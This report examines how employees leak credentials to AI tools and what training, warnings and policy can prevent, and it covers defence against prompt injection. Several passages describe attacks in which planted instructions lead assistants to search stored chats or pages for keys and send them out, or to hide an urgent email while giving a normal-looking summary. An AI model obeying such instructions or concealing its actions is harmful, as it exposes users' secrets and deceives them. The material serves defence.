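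The scan covered public training datasets, which anyone can download and which include copies of web pages and program code. Its total therefore cannot show how many passwords OpenAI, Anthropic or Google hold in customers' private chats, or how many would remain after those companies filtered the data.

Ayrey traces one key from a chatbot to a published dataset. Someone pasted code containing a working AWS key, linked to a Brazilian lending company, into a chatbot. The conversation became part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a published collection of a million conversations from free research chatbots. Other people copied the dataset, and Truffle found the key about 18 times. Removing the original conversation would not have removed the copies. Conversations from a business account would not normally end up in such a dataset, but an employee's conversations with a free chatbot could if its terms allow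 the operator to publish them.

### A stored key as a target for prompt injection

A credential that stays in an employee's own account can be stolen without any breach at the provider. Prompt injection can retrieve it if an agent has access to the place where it is stored and a way to send data out. The theft could happen like this:

1. In March, an employee pastes a database password into an assistant to fix a connection problem. The assistant solves it, and the application saves the chat.
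2. In June, the company turns on a feature that lets the assistant search past conversations.
3. In September, the employee asks the assistant to summarise some emails. One comes from an attacker and contains instructions to look for passwords.
4. The assistant searches the old chats, finds the password and sends it to the attacker through one of its tools.

The employee made the mistake six months before the attack and did nothing unusual on the day it happened. The attacker did not need to know that the password existed, because an instruction to look for any credentials would be enough. The outsider who searched Together AI's prompt samples took a similar approach.

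Attackers can also target an assistant's memory. If the assistant saves the details of a project, it could save a key among them. The key could then stay in memory long after the original chat, as the attacker's instruction did in Leong's experiments. Deleting the chat does not necessarily delete a memory the assistant made from it.

The third common place is a connected file. People often save useful chatbot answers in a shared document, along with whatever they pasted into the question. Varonis showed that an injection can reach secrets stored this way by getting Atlassian's Rovo assistant to reveal an API key from a Confluence page. Even if the page's usual readers are all trustworthy, the assistant can read it for any of them, including one who has just opened an attacker's link.

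Zero retention at the model provider does not prevent any of these thefts, because the chat history, the memory and the shared document are held by the application or the employer. When the assistant retrieves the stored credential, it sends it to the model again. Deleting the old chat removes one copy that an attacker could steal, but the employee would first have to remember that the chat contained a credential.

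## What do experiments show about security training?

In the best experiments on security training, employees became slightly better at avoiding phishing emails, or no better. In phishing, an attacker poses as a trusted sender to get someone to click a link, open a file or give away a password. The researchers counted clicks and reports of suspicious emails. None measured how often staff paste credentials into AI tools, so their results are only indirect evidence about that mistake.

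Such trials are fairly easy to run because many employers already test their staff with fake phishing emails. An employee who clicks a link in one usually lands on a web page that explains the mistake. Researchers call this embedded training.

### The UC San Diego Health trial

UC San Diego Health, a large Californian healthcare organisation, sent its staff fake phishing emails in eight monthly rounds during 2023. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed the results for 19,789 employees. The organisation used ten different emails and sent each employee one a month. It had randomly assigned everyone to one of five groups of about 3,950 people, and the groups saw different pages after clicking:

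- an error page that did not mention phishing (the control group)
- a page of general tips
- a general question-and-answer exercise
- a page of tips about the email the employee had just fallen for
- a question-and-answer exercise about that email

Clicking the link counted as a failure. Employees received the emails in different orders, so that fewer clicks on an easy email in a later month would not look like the result of training.

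Averaged over the ten emails, 13.76% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.04% of the four trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. For every 1,000 emails, training would prevent about 17 clicks and leave about 120. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* rounds the difference to a 2% reduction in the likelihood of clicking, which readers could mistake for a relative change. In relative terms, Ho and colleagues found that training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5%, after adjusting for which email people received and how often they had failed before.

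The choice of email mattered far more than the training:

| Subject of the fake email | Control group | Four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.62% | 1.52–2.41% |
| Login account | 3.44% | 0.97–1.27% |
| Building evacuation | 11.67% | 8.25–9.32% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.39% | 16.37–20.07% |
| Holiday policy | 31.02% | 29.85–31.99% |

Only 9.7% of employees clicked in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth month. Embedded training reaches only people who click, so it misses many who will fail a later test. The 1.7 points therefore measure the effect of running the programme, including on employees who never saw a training page. The effect on those who read one could be larger.

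The organisation also required all staff to take an online security course every year. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently employees had taken it and how likely they were to click. People who had finished the course within the past month did about as well as those who were overdue to repeat it. The study had no group that had never taken the course, so it could not have detected a benefit that lasted for years. But if the course worked mainly by refreshing people's memories, those who had taken it recently should have done better.

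### What people did on the training page

More than three-quarters of visits to the training page lasted less than a minute. Depending on the version, 37–51% lasted zero seconds, although software that blocks scripts may account for some of those. Employees completed the training in only 24% of all visits. The completion rate was 23% on a first visit and 24% on later ones, so employees do not seem to have grown tired of the training.

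Interactive training looked more promising among the people who finished it. Employees who completed at least one interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who were sent one but completed none. The static pages showed no such difference.

However, employees chose whether to finish, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues argue that this self-selection cannot be the whole explanation, because careful people should also have finished the static pages and then done better. But finishing the interactive version was probably a stronger sign of a careful person, because employees had to answer every question, whereas on a static page they could scroll down and press a button.

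Comparing everyone assigned to each version of the training avoids self-selection. In that comparison, the interactive exercises had almost no advantage, with average failure rates between 11.9% and 12.2% in all four trained groups. This may be because so few people completed the exercises. Ho and colleagues did not establish whether the rest would benefit if persuaded to finish.

They also found that the odds of failing rose by 18.5% with each additional static page an employee had completed. Self-selection could explain some of this too, since only people who keep clicking get to complete several pages.

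### The ETH Zurich study

An earlier trial found that embedded training made employees more likely to fall for phishing. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, studied 14,733 employees of a large company with businesses in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Over 15 months from July 2019, the company sent each employee eight fake phishing emails. Half of the employees, chosen at random, saw a training page if they fell for one, but they did not have to read it.

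The half assigned to training clicked 3,593 times and the other half 3,087 times. The gap was wider for dangerous actions, such as typing a password into the fake website, which the training half took 2,730 times and the other half 2,155 times.

Lain and colleagues suggest that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, and not all of them had seen the page, so this explanation is tentative.

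Warnings worked much better than training. The company sent a third of the employees fake emails with a short warning that the email looked suspicious, and another third got a longer warning that gave reasons. Employees clicked 3,964 times without a warning, 1,427 times with the short one and 1,289 times with the long one. The short warning cut clicks by 64%, and the extra detail made no significant difference.

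That figure probably overstates what warnings would achieve in everyday use. The company put them only on its own fake emails, so employees could learn that a warning meant a test. A real email filter also flags some genuine messages, so people may start to ignore its warnings.

The company also gave about 21,000 employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. On average, around 10% of the reports of a fake email arrived within five minutes and 30–40% within half an hour. About two-thirds of reports were correct. Software sorted them first, leaving the IT department only one or two a day to check by hand. Employees kept reporting throughout the 15 months, and those who were told they had caught a malicious email later reported more. In the last five months, their reports covered 252 real phishing campaigns.

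These good results for reporting don't show an effect of training, because everyone in the study had the button, including the half who never saw the training page.

### Compulsory training and larger effects

Lain and colleagues did not test compulsory training, and two later studies did, with different results.

In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) report a trial at an American financial technology firm. They randomly assigned employees to a video course, the same course followed by interactive exercises, or no training until after the test. The test was one fake phishing email, sent after everyone in the trained groups had finished the training.

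| Group | People | Clicked | Reported the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 462 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Video course | 6,023 | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| Video course and exercises | 6,026 | 10.4% | 9.9% |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. The untrained group was small because the firm had to train most employees to comply with regulations. By a rough calculation from these rates, the true effect of training could be anything from a fall of about two percentage points in the click rate to a rise of about three and a half. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, but it cannot rule out one as small as that at UC San Diego Health.

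Training may have helped with the hardest emails, where its effect was about nine points more favourable than with the easiest ones. That estimate depends on clicks by probably fewer than 200 untrained people, so another trial would need to confirm it.

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues reported a much larger effect in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025). They followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 related companies through 2024. Anyone who fell for a fake email had to complete a short course before going back to work. The share of fake emails that succeeded fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

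Tóth and colleagues credit the training with halving the rate, but they had no untrained group to compare against. Their emails varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from zero to 36%, so a different mix of emails could have changed the monthly rate. The lowest rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many employees were on holiday.

They also report that about 70% of the people who fell for one email never fell for another. This doesn't show how many of them learned something, because an average of only 5.1% of recipients fell for each email. At that rate, somebody who had learned nothing would still have a 77% chance of avoiding the next five. Some may well have learned something, though, since people who have already clicked once are probably easier to fool than average.

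*Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention* (Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues, June 2026) tested a message meant to make Norwegian hospital staff notice when their actions conflicted with their beliefs about security. Of the 32 people who saw the message, 44% later clicked on a fake phishing email, compared with 65% of the 34 who did not see it. The groups were very small, and the difference was not statistically significant.

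Training can look successful in one study and useless in another partly because studies measure different outcomes. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) combined the results of 69 studies in a meta-analysis, *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users*. They expressed the effects in standard deviations to compare tests with different scales. Training improved knowledge, attitudes and similar measures by 1.02 standard deviations, a large effect. For behaviour, the estimate was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80, which includes zero.

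Prümmer and colleagues report an interval for training's effect on behaviour that includes both no effect and a large one, which is too wide to support their conclusion that current training is clearly unable to change behaviour. With the effect this uncertain, an employer should not treat a good quiz score as proof that staff will act differently.

### The case for training

In SC Media's *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, Roger Grimes replied to Ho and colleagues. Grimes works for KnowBe4, the company that supplied UC San Diego Health's annual course. He argues that such studies never run training the way KnowBe4 recommends, which includes sending a fake phishing email at least once a month. He says click rates fall from more than 30% among new customers to under 5%.

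Grimes admits to a bias and doesn't mention an untrained group for comparison in the reply. UC San Diego Health could have cut its click rate from about 31% to 2% by sending the fake email about passwords instead of the one about holiday policy, even if staff had learned nothing. Infrequent testing probably doesn't explain the weak results there, since staff received a fake email every month.

A better defence of training is that most programmes deliver it badly, and a page that people close immediately is a poor test of good teaching. Rozema and Davis partly answer this, because the employees in their trained groups had all finished the course and still did no better. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, describes a similar result from a 2019 study at an American healthcare organisation. Staff who had clicked on at least five fake emails had to take extra training, and they remained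 more likely to click than their colleagues. But people can finish a compulsory course without paying attention, so neither study rules out a benefit from training that holds their interest.

The design of the training page may also matter. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 rounds of fake emails that a university sent to 19,341 employees. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of the gap reflected lasting differences between employees, but Hydari and colleagues attribute 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points of it to clicking and seeing the training page.

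That added risk largely disappeared when the page explicitly asked people to report suspicious emails or built its lesson around emotions or mental shortcuts. Pages that marked the warning signs in the email slightly increased the added risk. But each round paired one email with one page, so the page's effect is hard to separate from the email's.

Simple reminders may provide much of whatever benefit training has. The ETH Zurich group's second study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), tested this. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, trained employees did no better than those who received only an email warning of consequences if they failed again. Cybersecurity Dive reports that even the employees most likely to fall for phishing found the training material unhelpful. Short reminders would also cost an employer much less than a course.

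Defenders of training can also argue that click rates miss the benefits of reporting. A company whose employees report an attack within minutes can block the email before others open it, even if a few have already clicked. Experts in Dawkins and Haney's *Beyond the Click* (2026) also call for more meaningful measures of training.

Whether training increases reporting is less clear. An abstract from CERIAS (2026), a security research centre at Purdue University, describes a trial in which people who had done interactive exercises reported phishing 37% more often than an untrained group. Rozema and Davis, also at Purdue, made the same three-way comparison, so the two accounts may share data. In their full results, the equivalent increase was only about 11%, which was not statistically significant.

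### From phishing to pasted credentials

To avoid phishing, an employee has to recognize a deception, and attackers can keep changing the story. By contrast, "never paste a key" is a fixed rule about something employees can see themselves doing.

| | Clicking on a phishing email | Pasting a credential into an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| What leads to the mistake? | An attacker designs the email to fool people | Haste, not knowing the rule, or a key hidden in a longer text |
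| What must the employee judge? | Whether the email is genuine | Whether the text contains a credential |
| Who else could notice? | Anyone who gets the same email | Often nobody, unless software scans prompts |

The small effect of training on phishing may therefore not carry over to pasted credentials. Some employees paste keys because nobody has told them that a chatbot may store the conversation, and a sentence or two could inform them. The meta-analysis suggests that training is good at improving this kind of knowledge. A fixed rule against pasting keys should also be easier to apply than advice about spotting lies.

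Knowing the rule helps less when someone pastes in a long log without reading it, or when a developer thinks the key itself is causing the error. Both are concentrating on the job, as the hospital staff presumably were when they closed the training page. This inattention should be a problem with pasted credentials as it is with phishing, because it doesn't depend on an attacker.

Pasted credentials also vary in how hard they are to spot, as the fake emails did. Staff would probably get excellent scores on a training exercise that put a password on a line of its own, but those scores would be weak evidence that they could spot a key inside a long database address.

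The email warnings worked, which suggests that a reminder at the moment of pasting would work better than a lesson months earlier. But in the ETH Zurich study, the company knew which emails were fake. A warning about a pasted key depends on software that can recognise keys, and people could start to dismiss the warnings after false alarms.

The findings on reporting phishing apply only partly to pasted keys. One alert employee can protect everyone who received the same phishing email, but colleagues never see a key pasted into a private chat, so the person who pasted it has to report it. In the ETH Zurich study, only 6% of the untrained people who fell for a fake email reported it immediately. Many of them may not have realised what had happened, whereas someone who has pasted a key can find it by rereading the prompt. Employers can make reporting easy and reply to each report, both of which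 seemed to help with phishing. Fast reporting matters because thieves in the Dragos experiment tried some stolen keys within hours.

None of this applies when a coding agent opens a settings file without being asked. Phishing trials also cannot show whether staff would notice a prompt injection, because staff may never see the attacker's text.

Prümmer suggests in *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs* (Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog) that each kind of security behaviour may need its own form of training. If so, employers need to test training on pasted credentials separately. They could train randomly chosen teams, scan every team's prompts with the same software, and compare how many working credentials the trained and untrained teams pasted and how quickly they reported them.

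Such a trial need not be enormous. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains a credential and training halves that rate. By a standard calculation, the trial would need about 47,000 prompts per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Employees in Akamai's data averaged 183 prompts each, so about 260 employees per group would write that many. The trial would actually need more employees, because prompts from the same person are not independent.

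## What can policy and training prevent when staff paste secrets?

Policy and training can stop some employees from pasting secrets, mainly those who don't know the rule or who would notice the credential if they took a little more care. Both have less effect on employees who think the risk is worth taking, and hardly any on a tool that collects a credential unasked. A large organisation will probably have some leaks every month even if its training works well, so staff also need to know how to report a leak quickly.

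### Four causes

A credential usually gets into a prompt for one of these reasons:

- The employee does not know the rule, or does not realise that a chatbot may store the text.
- The employee knows the rule but slips, for instance by pasting a long log without reading it.
- The employee knows the rule and breaks it because the AI tool saves time.
- A tool collects the credential without anyone asking it to.

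| Cause | Training | Written policy | Approved tool | Warning before sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not knowing the rule | Can supply the missing fact | Helps staff who have read it | Sends the key to a company under contract, but does not stop the paste | Can teach the rule when it is needed |
| Slipping | Can build a habit of checking | Adds little | Limits who receives the key | Probably helps most, if the software recognises the key |
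| Judging it worthwhile | Can show that a placeholder works as well | May deter people, or make them hide what they do | Removes much of the reason to use a personal account | Easy to dismiss |
| A tool collecting it | Helps only the people who set up the tool | Can say which tools and folders are allowed | Depends on the tool's settings | Usually never appears, because nobody pastes anything |

One engineer interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of software developers, says that vulnerabilities "come from people, not from the tools". He advises colleagues not to share anything that exposes client details, security keys or the design of a system. This is good advice for anyone typing a prompt, but it would not have stopped the coding agents that opened settings files on their own.

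### How many employees know the rule?

In the 2025–26 edition of CybSafe's *Oh, Behave!*, a survey of security habits, 52% of employed participants had never had training on the security or privacy risks of AI tools. ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools* reports that the figure was 58% among people who used AI.

Estimates of how many employers have an AI policy vary widely. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that two in five employees in a global survey said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI. But in a survey of office professionals by the software company PagerDuty, 86% said their organisation had an AI policy, according to TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'*. The surveys asked different people different questions, and some employers may have written policies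 between the two surveys.

Even an employee who has read the policy may not know whether an API key counts as "confidential information". A better rule would tell staff never to put a password, key or access token into a prompt in any AI tool.

Another lesson on the same subject is unlikely to help people who already know what to do but don't do it. In the next edition of CybSafe's survey, *Oh, Behave!* (2026), 21% of people said they knew how to create strong passwords but didn't, though the question was not about AI tools.

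### Warnings before a prompt is sent

In the ETH Zurich phishing study, a warning on the email worked much better than training. Two research groups have tested something similar for chatbots. Both used personal data such as names and addresses, so their results are indirect evidence about passwords and keys.

Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, gave ten computer science students tasks such as summarising emails and searching a rental contract. They did not tell the students that the study was about privacy. In the second of two sessions, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send a name, address, US social security number or similar detail. The panel listed these details and let the student replace each one with a label, a fake value or, for some details, a less specific version. Students could also send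 the message unchanged.

Without the panel, none of the students replaced anything, and only one tried to leave out some of the details. With the panel, three of the ten students replaced every item it flagged, five replaced some, one sent everything unchanged, and one hardly used the chatbot. Four students also started removing details by hand, but only after seeing the panel at least once.

Ten students are too few to show how large the effect would be in a workforce. The panel also always came in the second session, so practice could have contributed, though practice alone is unlikely to explain a change from no students to eight.

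By design, the panel missed some sensitive data, such as bank account numbers. Only one student looked for details it had missed. Four others noticed some, or realised there might be some, but did nothing. A tool that warns about common types of key could similarly make employees less careful with a type it does not recognise. One student stopped replacing details after turning off the chatbot's memory and the use of his chats for training, although the chatbot would still receive everything he sent.

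The students may also have learned something that lasted. A companion paper, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026), reports what the ten students said about how to protect sensitive details. Three mentioned replacing them before the study, and all ten did at least a week after it. But the number who mentioned leaving them out fell from ten to four, perhaps because the panel was fresh in their minds. These were survey answers, and the researchers did not check what the students typed into chatbots afterwards.

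A larger experiment suggests that a warning needs to point to the exact text. Li, Xiao and Li (2026), in *Disclose with Care*, had a chatbot interview 188 people about using AI in job interviews. They randomly assigned participants to one of three groups:

- One group could not edit the transcript.
- Another could edit it freely before sharing it with the researchers.
- The last saw personal details highlighted, with a suggested replacement for each, and could accept or ignore the suggestions.

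Highlighting cut the number of personal details by 41.2%. With free editing, the number rose by 2.6% because some people added information. Yet the two groups that could edit felt about equally in control of their privacy. So "Check your prompt before you send it" is probably weak advice on its own, and staff who follow it may feel safer than they are.

Warnings about keys could work better than this. The students often kept a name because they thought the chatbot needed it for the task, but a model almost never needs the real value of a key. The warnings could also work worse, because a developer with a broken payment system is in more of a hurry than the people in Li and colleagues' study, who had time to review a finished transcript.

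Most evidence from real workplaces comes from vendors. In older data from the security company Netskope, reported in Intelligent CIO Africa, 57% of users changed what they were doing after a warning. The data had no comparison group, and some of those users may have sent the same text from a phone. Netskope also reported that 35% of organisations used such warnings for AI tools by early 2025.

### What useful training would contain

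The most useful skill to teach is replacing a credential with a placeholder, a label that stands in for the real value. Suppose a developer wants to ask why an ordering program cannot take payments. The program's log contains a password and an API key, both invented for this example:

```
login failed  user=orders  password=plum-Kettle-58  host=db3
payment refused  key=demo_7Qx4mT29vLk8  status=401
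```

Before pasting the log into a chatbot, the developer replaces both:

```
login failed  user=orders  password=[DB_PASSWORD]  host=db3
payment refused  key=[PAYMENTS_KEY]  status=401
```

The edited log still shows that the database refused the login and the payment service rejected the key, which is enough for the model to suggest likely causes. A developer who suspects the key itself can check whether it has expired or is missing a character, and then tell the model the result.

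Staff should replace each secret with its own label. Some students in the study by Hadi Nezhad and colleagues decided against replacing names because the chatbot could then no longer tell two people apart. Numbered or descriptive labels solve this problem. Training should also stress that staff must replace secrets before they send the prompt. One student asked the chatbot to replace the names in some emails, but by then it had already received them.

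#### Checking logs

The students who removed details by hand mostly caught the ones that were easy to spot, such as those at the top or bottom of a document. In a log, the password is often in the middle of a long line. Staff could practise on a realistic log in three steps:

1. Copy the log into a plain text editor, not straight into the chat.
2. Cut it down to the error and the few lines around it.
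3. Search what is left for words such as "password", "key", "token" and "secret".

The search will miss a password that has no label, so cutting the text down probably matters more. Ten lines are also easier to read than 300.

#### Knowing the approved accounts

An employee can easily mistake a personal account for a company one. Akamai found that 14.39% of workplace AI conversations went through personal licences registered with a work email address. The employer has no control over those accounts, but an employee who sees the company address may assume it does. Training should therefore show staff how to recognise the approved account on screen, for example by where the company's name appears.

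The rule against pasting keys should apply to approved accounts too, because several companies may handle the prompt and any of them may keep a copy.

#### Reporting a mistake

Staff should report a pasted credential at once, saying which credential it was, which tool they used and when. The credential's owner can then rotate it, and the security team can check whether anyone has used it since. Staff should also delete the chat later, but this does not cancel the credential.

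People who are afraid of blame tend to hide the mistake. Eric Fourrier, chief executive of GitGuardian, says in an interview with Zorz (2026), *What a security leader should tell the CEO about leaked credentials*, that people who realise they have published a secret in code may instinctively delete the code or make it private. This makes the mistake harder to see, but the key still works. GitGuardian found that more than 90% of leaked credentials were still active days after it had notified the people associated with them.

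Fourrier argues that employers should not punish the person who reports a mistake. Promising this would cost an employer nothing, but staff may doubt the promise. In the PagerDuty survey, 48% of those caught breaking an AI policy had faced formal discipline. An employee who has pasted a key into a banned chatbot would have to admit both using the chatbot and exposing the key, so saying nothing may seem safer.

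An employer could deal with this by promising in writing not to discipline staff for pasting a credential if they report it the same day, even if they used a tool they shouldn't have. Some rule-breaking would go unpunished, but the employer would find out about keys it needs to cancel.

### Bans and hidden use

In 2023, Samsung discovered that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot, and banned its staff from using generative AI tools, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). At the time, employers had few business versions of chatbots to offer instead. The ban could reduce later leaks but not recover the code already uploaded.

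Surveys suggest that many people ignore such bans. In the PagerDuty survey, 66% of office professionals had done work with AI tools they thought their employer did not permit. The figure was 72% in organisations with at least 1,500 people and 60% in smaller ones. A third of AI users said they would avoid telling their managers. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, and 61% had avoided revealing that they had used it.

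These figures don't measure leaks, but hidden use makes a leak harder to deal with, because the security team does not know which tools to check and the employee has a reason to keep quiet.

Fewer workers may be passing off AI-generated work as their own. In a survey of 2,037 American workers by the software company WalkMe, the share who admitted doing so fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit*). However, people who are more open about using AI in general can still hide their use of a banned tool.

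#### Why people break the rule

In the PagerDuty survey, 44% of respondents had used AI to get around the limits of approved software, and 72% thought they understood how to use AI in their jobs better than the teams that managed it. 81% said that leadership operated under different standards. More training on the rule would not address any of these complaints.

Banning AI tools can take away help that some employees need. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom secretly used generative AI where their employers prohibited it. One described the awkwardness of searching for an earlier chat message during a meeting while colleagues waited. Another, who sometimes managed other employees, had "turned a blind eye" to unauthorised use. An employer that bans such a tool needs to offer these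 employees an alternative that meets the same need.

#### Blocking and approved alternatives

Blocking a website is stronger than a written ban, and it works on company computers. Netskope reports that after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 chatbot in January 2025, people in 91% of organisations tried to use it, and 75% of organisations blocked it completely. Attempts soon fell. But Netskope sees only the traffic that passes through its own service, and it warns that blocking can lead people to use their own devices or mobile connections. Some of the fall may therefore have come from people switching to their phones.

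Staff accept a block more easily when they have another tool that does the same job. Netskope found in its 2026 report that the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% in a year, while the share using company accounts rose from 25% to 62%. This fits the idea that people stop using personal accounts when their employer gives them a good alternative, but doesn't prove it, because many of the same companies were also tightening their controls.

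The number of people using personal accounts probably still went up, because the average organisation had three times as many AI users by the end of the year. A company that started with 100 AI users, 78 of them on personal accounts, would have 300 a year later, with 141 (47%) on personal accounts. This estimate is rough because it combines averages from different organisations. About 9% of users had both kinds of account, so providing an approved tool does not guarantee that people will use only that one.

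#### The CISA case

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had a block on ChatGPT but allowed exceptions. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, blocked ChatGPT for all employees when CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, arrived in May 2025, and he asked for special access soon afterwards, according to Mediaite's *Trump's Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT*. Politico reported on 27 January 2026 that he had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer.

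The uploads set off automatic security alerts and led to a department review, according to four officials cited in TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*. In a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal*, CISA said that Gottumukkala had last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025 under an authorised temporary exception, and that the agency still blocked the tool by default.

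In a letter dated 5 February, Senator Charles Grassley (2026) asked Gottumukkala whether the report was accurate, whether he had received any guidance on using ChatGPT, and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove the documents. The answer about guidance would help identify the cause. Gottumukkala may have shared the documents by accident, believed that his exception covered them, or decided that the work justified the risk.

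An employer that grants an exception should state which tool and which data it covers, and for how long, because permission to use a tool is different from permission to put any document into it. The alerts also seem to have worked on the agency's most senior official, whom a junior colleague might have hesitated to challenge.

### What the EU AI Act requires

From February 2025, the European Union's AI Act required organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and understand its risks. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI softened this requirement from 27 July 2026.

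Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who use AI on their behalf, such as contractors. They must consider what those people already know and how they will use the AI. The amended article explicitly exempts organisations from guaranteeing any particular level of literacy. *AI literacy*, a guidance page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the duty applies to organisations of any size and covers ordinary chatbots.

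The law does not require a course, a certificate or an AI officer. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends that organisations keep records of what they have done, and notes that a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm.

The article does not mention passwords or keys. A short lesson on placeholders and reporting would fit its purpose, because the definition of literacy includes awareness of the harm AI can cause. But an employer could probably comply with a general course that never mentions credentials. An attendance record is evidence that the employer took measures, but it does not show whether staff now paste fewer keys.

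### What halving the risk would achieve

Suppose an employer has 1,000 staff and each has a 1% chance of pasting a live key in a given month. The expected number of leaks is 1,000 × 0.01, or 10 a month. If they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^1000, which is more than 99.99%.

Halving each person's risk through training would be a far better result than the best phishing trials found. It would cut the expected number of leaks to five, but the chance of at least one would still be 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99.3%.

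| Reduction in each person's risk | Expected leaks per month | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | More than 99.99% |
| 50% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 90% | 1 | 63% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 10% |

The 1% is an assumption to keep the arithmetic simple, and real employees do not paste secrets independently of one another. A single broken login might lead several members of a team to paste the same key on the same afternoon. Because leaks would cluster in this way, more months would pass without one than the table suggests.

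Training that halves the risk can make a theft much less likely even if, as in the table, it barely changes the chance of at least one leak. Most leaked keys may never reach a thief. If each had a 1% chance of being stolen and used, 120 leaks a year would give about a 70% chance of at least one theft, and 60 leaks would give about a 45% chance.

Reporting leaks quickly, so that the keys can be cancelled, could help even more than reducing the number of leaks. Ten leaked keys that each stay active for 30 days can be used for a total of 300 days. Halving the number of leaks cuts that to 150 days, while cancelling all ten keys within a day cuts it to at most 10. The benefit would be smaller against thieves who try a key within hours.

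## Can trained staff notice or stop a prompt injection?

Trained staff will probably miss most prompt injections, because they often cannot see the attacker's text and the assistant's answer usually looks normal. In a study of 303 people working with compromised agents, participants noticed something odd in fewer than one task in ten when their only warning was a disclaimer at the start. Staff can do more before a task begins by choosing which accounts the assistant can use and which documents it reads.

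### Where a person could step in

Software developers supervise agents in at least four ways, according to Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They set limits beforehand, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the result. Anyone trying to stop an injection has similar opportunities:

| Moment | What the user can see | What the user may not see |
|---|---|---|
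| Before the assistant reads something | The document, email or page as it looks on screen | Hidden text, and anything the assistant finds for itself |
| While it works | A progress message or a list of tool calls | What data each call contains |
| When it asks for approval | A command or a short description | What the command will do and where data will go |
| When the answer appears | The answer | Any action the answer leaves out |

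### Before the assistant reads anything

Training cannot teach staff to recognise a prompt injection they never see. A document can contain text that software reads but people don't see, such as white letters on a white page, so someone who checks it carefully will still find nothing wrong. In a zero-click attack such as EchoLeak, the employee may never open the message.

Visible instructions can be just as hard to spot. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes an attack that used a public bug report on GitHub. The report looked genuine, so a developer would ask an agent to deal with it as part of normal work. In another case, the instruction was hidden in an add-on the user already trusted.

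*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) compared versions of business emails that differed in only one clause. In the manipulative version, the clause claimed an authority that the user had not given. The detection program Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An employee might do better because they know what they have authorised, but they would have to read the email, which people often use an assistant to avoid.

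Staff can judge where a document came from much more easily than they can find an injected instruction in it. They can therefore treat every CV, web page and outside email as a possible source of such instructions.

### While the assistant works

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about supervising agents and then surveyed 115. The practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could review, such as output and changes to files. They understood less clearly how agents used data out of view, where a leak would happen.

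A complete list of tool calls could expose the leak, but few people keep or check one. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents and found that only 20% logged or audited their agents' actions. The most common reason for stepping in, cited by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Developers would not have that reason to stop an injected agent that also did the task well.

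### When the answer appears

A normal-looking answer does not show that an agent has behaved safely, as in the Silent Egress experiment. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which attackers generally had to make an agent do something harmful and then give an answer with no sign of it. The 464 competitors succeeded 8,648 times in about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contained instructions for the model to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The user would have received a normal-looking summary and missed the deadline.

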